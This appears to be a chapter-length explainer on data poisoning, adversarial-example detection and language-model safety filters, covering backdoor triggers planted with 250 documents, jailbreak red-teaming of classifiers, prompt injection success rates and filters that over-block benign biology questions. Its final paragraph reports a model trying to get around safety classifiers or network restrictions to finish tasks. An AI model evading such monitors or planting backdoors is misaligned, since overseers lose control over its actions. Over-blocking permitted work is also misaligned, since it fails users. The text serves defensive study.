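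Repeated refitting can make this worse. In the example of the average, suppose the engineers move the filter's centre to the new estimate and collect fresh data, again with 3% of the accepted points at the filter's edge. If the clean points cluster tightly around the true mean, the filter still accepts nearly all of them, and they keep the centre about 0.09 from the true mean. But if the clean points are spread evenly over a range much wider than the filter, the accepted clean points average out to the filter's current centre, wherever that is. Each refit then moves the centre another 0.09, and after 50 refits it has moved 4.5 units, though no single step looked alarming. A failing sensor can shift a refitted filter in the same way, but an attacker can choose the direction.

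One remedy is to fit the filter only to data from a trusted source. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) warns that this makes the trusted data a particularly valuable target, since contaminated examples whose labels look correct may get past the people who check them.

Another defence is to use an estimate that a few extreme points can't move far. If the clean points follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 3% of all points lie at 1,000 units, the mean moves by 30 but the median by only about 0.04. Finding an equally robust centre is much harder when each point has thousands of measurements. The 2018 paper credits several later groups with methods that need much weaker assumptions about the clean data than earlier ones did.

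### How few documents it takes

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word). The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 contaminated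 documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked on models of every size.

| Model | Training text | Share from 250 contaminated documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

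The largest model had more than twenty times as much clean text to dilute the contamination, but this made no visible difference. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant, the number of contaminated documents again mattered most. Raising the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether the attack succeeded.

Souly and colleagues studied a hidden tendency to produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but does little damage. More complicated behaviour may take more documents to implant. The largest model they tested was small by commercial standards, and they did not test whether the hidden behaviour would survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

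A guarantee like that of Steinhardt and colleagues would help little here, even if it applied to deep networks. It limits the average loss on ordinary data, but the contaminated models did well on such data and caused harm only when the phrase appeared.

The result is also a problem for filters that look for rare documents. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If a filter removes the strangest 1% and happens to catch all 250 contaminated documents, it has removed 2.6 million documents, of which about one in 10,000 is contaminated. That is too many to check by hand. Discarding them unread might not shrink the dataset much, but the model would lose much of its text in minor languages and specialist notation, which is also unusual.

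Developers have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developers can then examine both the data and the trained model for as long as they like. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides the defences into those that remove suspicious examples before training, those that reduce their influence during training, and those that look for signs of contamination in the finished model. The third group needs access to the model's inner workings and a small set of clean data.

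### Contaminated data that looks normal

Searching for rare examples doesn't help if the contaminated ones aren't rare. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on fine-tuning data from outside contributors, and also had a language model judge each example's quality. Most versions of these filters found none of the contaminated examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers on the expected subjects. An SVDD boundary would have the same difficulty.

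*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for pairs of images and captions, instead ranks the examples by several measures and removes those that consistently come near the top. A clean photograph with an odd caption might rank high on one measure by chance, but it is less likely to do so on all of them. The filter also adjusts how many examples it removes, since the defender doesn't know how much of the collection is contaminated. To check that the choice of examples mattered, the researchers compared the filter with other ways of removing the same number of examples. Any filter that discards a tenth of the data will remove some contamination by luck, so tests without such a comparison can make the filter look better than it is.

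The same paper describes filtering as an arms race, because a filter may detect features that an attack doesn't need. In that case, an attacker can change those features and keep the attack's effect.

Contaminated text can also reach a model after training, when a system looks up documents to help answer a question. *TRIS* (2026) proposes a filter between the search and the model. Its first layer converts the retrieved documents into lists of numbers, using a different model from the one that ran the search. A document tailored to fool one of these models may not fool the other. The layer then groups similar documents and keeps only the largest group, or keeps everything if no group has a clear majority. This rule depends on most of the retrieved documents being sound. On an obscure question with few relevant pages, contaminated documents could form the majority, and the filter would drop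 the genuine ones.

### Filtering out a hazardous subject

The filters described so far protect a model from learning something false or harmful to its performance. A developer may also want to keep accurate, well-written text out of the training data because someone could misuse the knowledge. Novelty detection does not help here, since such text may be ordinary science, so the filter needs examples of the subject it should remove.

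O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter of this kind for knowledge related to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the prompts and replies, but a downloaded copy doesn't include those filters.

The first stage of the filter searches each document for terms on a list. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The second stage uses a small language model, which the researchers trained on documents labelled by experts and by another model, to estimate the probability that each remaining document contains hazardous material. The filter removes a document if this probability is above a threshold.

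The first stage takes little compute and avoids most of the processing, but the second stage can't recover anything the first one misses. If each stage caught 95% of the hazardous documents it received, the two together would catch about 90%. Using the word list alone avoids the second stage's misses but removes more harmless documents. In the last part of training, which uses selected high-quality text, the list alone removed 9.36% of the documents and the two stages together removed 4.96%.

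The whole filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model and took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

The researchers first had to fix the test they used to measure what the models knew. Its questions were multiple choice, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore left out the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also wrote a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. On that version, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

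The filtered models also substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Those safeguards modify a finished model so that it can't easily use what it has learned. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles soon undid them, but didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This is a good argument for filtering early, since unrelated training can't bring back knowledge that a model never had.

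O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged several limits. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be collecting good training material, because someone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run many thousands. Their test covers background knowledge related to the hazard, not the ability to cause harm. A filtered model also answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may get back much of what the filter removed. Adding one of the earlier safeguards helped with this, but no combination withstood both further training and a supplied passage at once.

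Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other groups had removed rude and abusive text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter can remove, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without any precise knowledge. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it directly.

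Removing whole documents is also imprecise. If a 5,000-word article contains one hazardous paragraph, the filter must either discard the whole article or keep the paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single tokens gives a better trade-off between hazardous knowledge removed and other knowledge kept, and that the labels guiding the removal needn't be perfect. The method became more effective as the models grew, but the tests stopped at about 7 billion parameters. The paper raises the possibility that much larger models could learn a hazardous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

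### Comparing an image with a simpler copy

An attacker who can't change the training data may still alter an input. Small changes to an image's pixels, often invisible to people, can make a network mislabel it. The altered image remains very close to a normal one, so a monitor that measures the distance between images has almost nothing to detect.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed a detector that simplifies an image and checks whether the network's answer changes. The detector can reduce the number of shades, for example by rounding each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to black or white. If an attacker has raised a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, rounding still turns it black, which removes the change. The detector can also replace each pixel with the median of a small group of neighbours, which removes isolated altered pixels.

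The network produces a probability for each class, p for the original image and q for the simplified one. The detector's score is

score = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which runs from 0 for identical answers to 2 for complete disagreement. If the network gives the original image a 95% probability of "cat" and 5% of "dog", and the simplified one 10% and 90%, the score is 0.85 + 0.85, or 1.7. Since different alterations respond to different kinds of simplification, the detector tries several and uses the highest score.

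Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only normal images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. The threshold for the CIFAR-10 photographs was 1.14, so the detector would reject the cat. With three simplified copies of each image, the network has to run four times per image.

Xu and colleagues tried eleven kinds of attack. On average, the detector caught 98% of the successful ones on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false alarm rates of around 5%. On CIFAR-10 it caught every successful attack of some kinds but only 21% of another, so an attacker who happened to use that kind would usually have escaped detection. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and the researchers said they could not guarantee its performance against an attacker who adapts to it.

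### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting that someone has altered an image is nearly as hard as working out what it originally showed, although detection may seem much easier.

A detector is robust up to a distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε of the original, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2 of the original.

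1. Run the detector on the image. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the attacker moved the original image by at most ε/2, which leaves the original within the search area, and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image first, that image is within ε/2 of the altered one and therefore within ε of the original. The detector is robust up to that distance and has accepted the image, so the image's label must be correct.

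Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every 0 as 000 and every 1 as 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three wrong digits to turn one valid word into the other. The receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the nearest valid word.

The argument is limited by the amount of computation the search requires. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be about 10^1,466 images to try. Nobody can build the classifier this way, so the theorem doesn't rule out a practical detector that works better than any practical classifier.

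Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the classifier needs no more training data than the detector. Researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computing time on each image, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits their robustness. A claim about a detector's robustness therefore deserves as much scepticism as the equivalent claim about a classifier at half the distance.

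He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. The table includes feature squeezing, the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues, and two 2019 detectors, one by Miller and colleagues and one by Roth and colleagues.

| Detector | Images | Implied accuracy under attack | Best known classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
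| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 66% | 79% |

Every row except the last is surprising. The comparison is a little unfair to feature squeezing, because Xu and colleagues had left open the question of adaptive attackers, and Tramèr treated results on a fixed set of attacks as if they covered the worst case. But a hurried engineer might read those results the same way. Detectors have often failed against attacks designed to evade them.

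Some defences come with a mathematical proof of how much alteration they can withstand, and their results fit the theory well. One such classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel value could change by up to 4 steps out of 255. A detector with the same kind of proof reached 37% at 8 steps. The option to reject images roughly doubled the change the defence could withstand at similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts, and brought no further gain.

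### Detectors in 2026

Recent work has concentrated on detectors that keep working when the attack or the network changes. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector built on models that process both images and text. The researchers trained it on one kind of attack and tested it on four others without retraining, and it still separated altered images from clean ones well. This is better evidence than a test on the training attack, where a detector may have learned only features specific to that attack. They also tested it against attacks designed with the detector in mind.

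*GraphRectify* (2026) transfers what a detector has learned from one network to another. It is meant for detectors that read a network's inner layers. When a company replaces the network, the number of values in those layers and their usual range may change, so the old detector no longer fits. The final test uses attacks designed to fool the new network and its detector together, because a detector that transfers well might also keep its old weaknesses, which other tests could miss.

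## Input and output filters for language models, 2022 to 2026

Developers of language models place monitors before and after the network, as the F-15's engineers did. One monitor checks the prompt before the model answers, and another checks the reply before a user reads it or a program acts on it. Most of these monitors look for named kinds of harmful content, such as help with making a chemical weapon, rather than measuring distance from normal data. A request for that help can be short, grammatical and made of common words, so a one-class classifier fitted to ordinary prompts would be unlikely to reject it, and more likely to reject a harmless question in Old Norse.

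This approach lacks the main attraction of SVDD, which engineers could fit without any examples of failures. A filter for named harms needs examples of each harm, as the filter for biological-weapons text in training data did. It also offers no particular protection against harms that nobody thought to name.

### Perplexity filtering

One kind of language-model filter does work like the older outlier checks. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For N tokens,

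perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four words of "Please close the door" probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 1,000^(1/4), or about 5.6. On average, each word is as hard to predict as a choice among 5.6 equally likely words. If the same words in scrambled order have probabilities of 0.001, 0.02, 0.0005 and 0.001, the perplexity is about 562. A filter with a threshold of 100 would accept the first text and reject the second.

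Some attack programs add garbled strings to a prompt, which have far higher perplexity than ordinary prompts, as *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) explains. A long prompt can dilute the effect. If 90 tokens have a perplexity of 3 and 10 garbled ones have a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 5.4. A windowed filter therefore scores short stretches separately, and in this example it would detect the garbled stretch.

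*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a perplexity filter on whole prompts and on windows of 10 tokens. Both versions caught all the garbled prompts. Both let through every harmful request in plain English, because the researchers had set the threshold at the highest score among those requests. The filter flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions from a standard test collection. Alon and Kamfonas also found many false alarms when they used perplexity alone, according to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences.

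According to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), perplexity filtering will probably work only on text that people can't read. The paper notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. Text in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data would probably cause the same problem. The check adds almost no computation because the model can calculate the probabilities during its normal processing.

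Perplexity filtering works poorly against fluent text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used perplexity to separate fluent documents planted by an attacker from genuine ones, and reports AUROC values of 0.548 and 0.760 on two collections. On a third collection, of financial texts, the AUROC was 0.197 because the planted documents were easier to predict than the genuine ones. Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier found the same reversal with pictures of house numbers.

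### From a written policy to a classifier

*Llama Guard* (2023) was an early filter for specific types of harm. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on examples labelled by type of risk, according to a summary in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024). The filter classifies prompts and replies as separate tasks and sorts harmful ones into six categories, such as violence and criminal planning. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the filter's instructions, without fully retraining it. On two standard tests, it did at least as well as commercial moderation tools.

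In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the training data for their filters from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that names both permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals. Listing permitted content matters because a filter that has learned only what to forbid tends to refuse harmless requests on related subjects too.

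A language model without safety training then wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. A second model removed any refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and otherwise altering these, and added harmless text from contractors. They fine-tuned two language models on this data, one to screen prompts and one to screen replies.

The prompt classifier checks whether the whole prompt breaks the rules. The reply classifier has to run before the reply is finished, because users see the words as the model produces them. After each token, it estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the first three estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the reply stops at the third token. Later in training, the researchers increasingly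 judged the classifier by its highest estimate so far, because the system can't take back words that the user has already read.

Besides stopping the reply, the system can refuse the prompt, pass it to a less capable model, or record the conversation for people to examine later. The software around the classifier has to carry out the chosen action. In one test, Sharma and colleagues found that a mistake in this software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered.

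### How the first version performed

In the first test, people tried to get past a prototype filter guarding Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. No report they submitted had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so the result is weak evidence that a filter practical enough to use would resist attack as well.

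The researchers then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted subjects and tested them on attack attempts assembled by software. A set of 5,681 attempts used techniques and text changes that were not in the training data.

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new attack attempts blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations | baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
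| Computation to run the system | baseline | 23.7% higher |

Refusals rose by 19 across the 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, as one would expect from a filter for chemical weapons.

On a random sample of prompts from the human test, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model protected only by its safety training. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The reply classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier.

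Anthropic produced all of these figures itself. The participants came from outside, but the company's researchers wrote the questions, designed the grading and measured the refusals on conversations that nobody else can examine.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A reply can look harmless on its own but harmful alongside the prompt that produced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate checks on prompts and replies with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then monitors the reply in that context. Their version needed 50% more computation than the two earlier checks combined.

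To save computation, the designers first screen every exchange with a classifier that takes less computing power. It sends suspicious exchanges to a better classifier instead of refusing them. Because its false alarms only use extra computing time, the designers could make it very sensitive.

The first stage of the final version is a linear probe, which needs even less computation. The probe multiplies the protected model's inner values by fixed weights and adds the results, so it needs no second network. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

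Training the probe raised a difficulty, because each example carries one label for the whole exchange. Two replies may open with the same harmless sentence, and only one of them may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for that sentence towards 50%. The researchers instead weighted the penalty at each position by

exp(score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all positions

where the score is the probe's logit. If the scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third receives about 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless without much penalty.

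They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so one odd token doesn't make the whole passage look harmful. Similarly, the F-15 filter had to distinguish a transient from a failure.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the second classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

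If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is −0.7, which corresponds to a 33% probability of harm. The classifier, which uses more information, can outweigh a moderately high score from the probe.

The table compares the four systems. A serious finding is a method that got a system to answer more than five of the eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

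| System | Computation, relative to the first | Serious findings per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and credible, but the gain in security is less certain because the last row is based on one serious finding in about 198,000 attempts. The first system had 13 in 695,000. If the final system were no better than the first, testers would expect between three and four findings in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate in the third row, the chance of one or none would be close to 50%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between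 tests.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on real traffic for a month. The probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges for the classifier, and the system would have refused about 0.05%. Even if every refused exchange were harmless, the false alarm rate would be only about that high. Like other records of alarms, these figures can't be used to calculate the detection rate.

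These figures again come from Anthropic alone. The UK and US government AI institutes attacked various versions of the system, but the paper doesn't give separate results for them. According to the paper, experts outside the paid programme found general methods of defeating the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Other developers use the same arrangement. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first check that needed little computation ruled out most of the image. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, alongside the model's own refusals and later searches for misuse.

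### When a filter refuses too much

The refusal rate of 0.05% applies to one filter at one threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong biological and hacking abilities, behind much stricter filters. When a filter fired, the system normally passed the request to a less capable model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Fable answered it normally soon afterwards.

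*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned outside test, sent 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam collection to Fable 5. Its filter blocked 43 of them, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
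| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Each subject had only 15 questions, so the true blocking rate for high-school biology could be as low as about 82%. The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects and doesn't describe ordinary use. Even so, the filter blocked beginners' questions more often than questions on viruses, which a filter that recognised dangerous biology would not do.

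In this test, which used Anthropic's coding tool, a blocked question also produced an error instead of an answer from another model. According to the test's report, one such error could halt a larger job shared by several agents.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. A user who gets slightly past the filter may then reach only requests in this band. After Amazon researchers found a gap in the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both versions and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were very strong.

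In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules, described permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally flags harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses, but it gives no detection rate. The 85% reduction is hard to judge without that rate, because a developer could get the same reduction by raising the classifier's threshold, which would miss more harmful requests.

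A filter for named harms can also produce fewer false alarms because its owner changes the list of harms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let the new model search for software vulnerabilities. Some requests that the old policy forbade are now permitted, so alarms could fall without the classifier becoming more accurate.

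False alarms also hurt business. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests, states that the model's filters still fire more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes another temporarily wider margin while engineers work on the false alarms.

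### Instructions hidden in documents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. It reads web pages, emails and files that its user didn't write, and someone can hide an instruction in them that the model follows as if the user had given it. Engineers call this prompt injection. "Forward this message to the accounts department" is a normal request from a user but may be an attack when it is hidden in a stranger's email.

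The monitor has to detect commands in text that should only inform the model, and a list of harmful subjects doesn't help much with that. It also has to check every document and tool result as well as the user's prompt, which makes false alarms more frequent. If an agent reads 200 documents during a task and the filter wrongly rejects one in 1,000, it will interrupt about 18% of tasks, assuming the errors are independent.

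Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, gave a rare direct comparison of attack success with and without such safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

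The safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the breaches that a persistent attacker would eventually have achieved. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded 86% of the time within ten tries. The actual success rate rose more slowly, which suggests that some test situations were much harder to attack than others. Averaging over situations or allowing only one attempt would hide this difference.

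Later models did far better. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

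It is unclear how much of the improvement came from filters. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, credited the near-zero rate to the model's training, probes for prompt injection and a restricted mode in the coding tool. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its additional production safeguards. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the Opus 5.5 card, which suggests that the model itself resists injection. This resistance can work even when a filter misses a hidden command, but it has to be retested after each retraining.

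### Languages, formats and long conversations

A trained filter is most reliable on text similar to its training examples. Sharma and colleagues found that blocking generally improved as they added more kinds of rewriting to the training data. Some of these rewrites were translations, which should help with languages other than English. Still, a high overall block rate can hide poor performance in one language. A filter that blocks 97% of harmful requests in English but only half of those in another language would still block nearly 95% overall if that language made up 5% of the test.

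Format affects false alarms as well. In the outside test of Fable 5, the filters let through all 15 exam questions on computer security, but Anthropic acknowledged false alarms during routine coding and debugging. One possible reason is that the cybersecurity filter responds more to working code than to facts about security. A test containing only exam questions would miss such false alarms.

Harm can also develop over several messages that are each harmless when read alone. A filter that scores one message at a time can miss this, a weakness it shares with a flight monitor that scores one reading at a time. The exchange classifier reads each part of a reply in the context of the whole conversation, so it can catch a combination that separate checks would miss. It can't connect separate conversations or accounts. To find those connections, Anthropic and OpenAI analyse records of past use.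 They can close an account based on what they find, but by then it is too late to block the reply.

The same problem affects testing. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports on an Anthropic paper that argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Results for Opus 5.5 show why developers need to test both single prompts and long conversations. In long conversations, the model handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns.

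### Shared blind spots

Two filters that each miss 5% of harmful requests will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, and 5% if they miss the same requests. Language-model filters can miss the same requests for several reasons. Anthropic made its classifiers by fine-tuning Claude models, trained them on examples that language models had written, and used them to guard other Claude models. If those models don't recognise some kind of harm, the examples may omit it and every filter may pass it.

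Cunningham and colleagues measured part of this overlap on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people attacking the system. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which slightly favours the combinations, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier. The result supports using monitors that read different things. But the probe and classifier had learned from the same policy and much the same examples, so both could still miss attacks that these didn't cover.

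Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had its models assess their own conversations after each reply. The assessment marks conversations for later review but doesn't block them. On Fable 5, it found 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't reflect harmful conversations that both systems missed.

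Self-assessment also depends on the model that needs watching. In its July 2026 summary of tests on Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs the company monitored. The network on the F-15 could produce a bad correction, but it could not interfere with the limiter that checked it.
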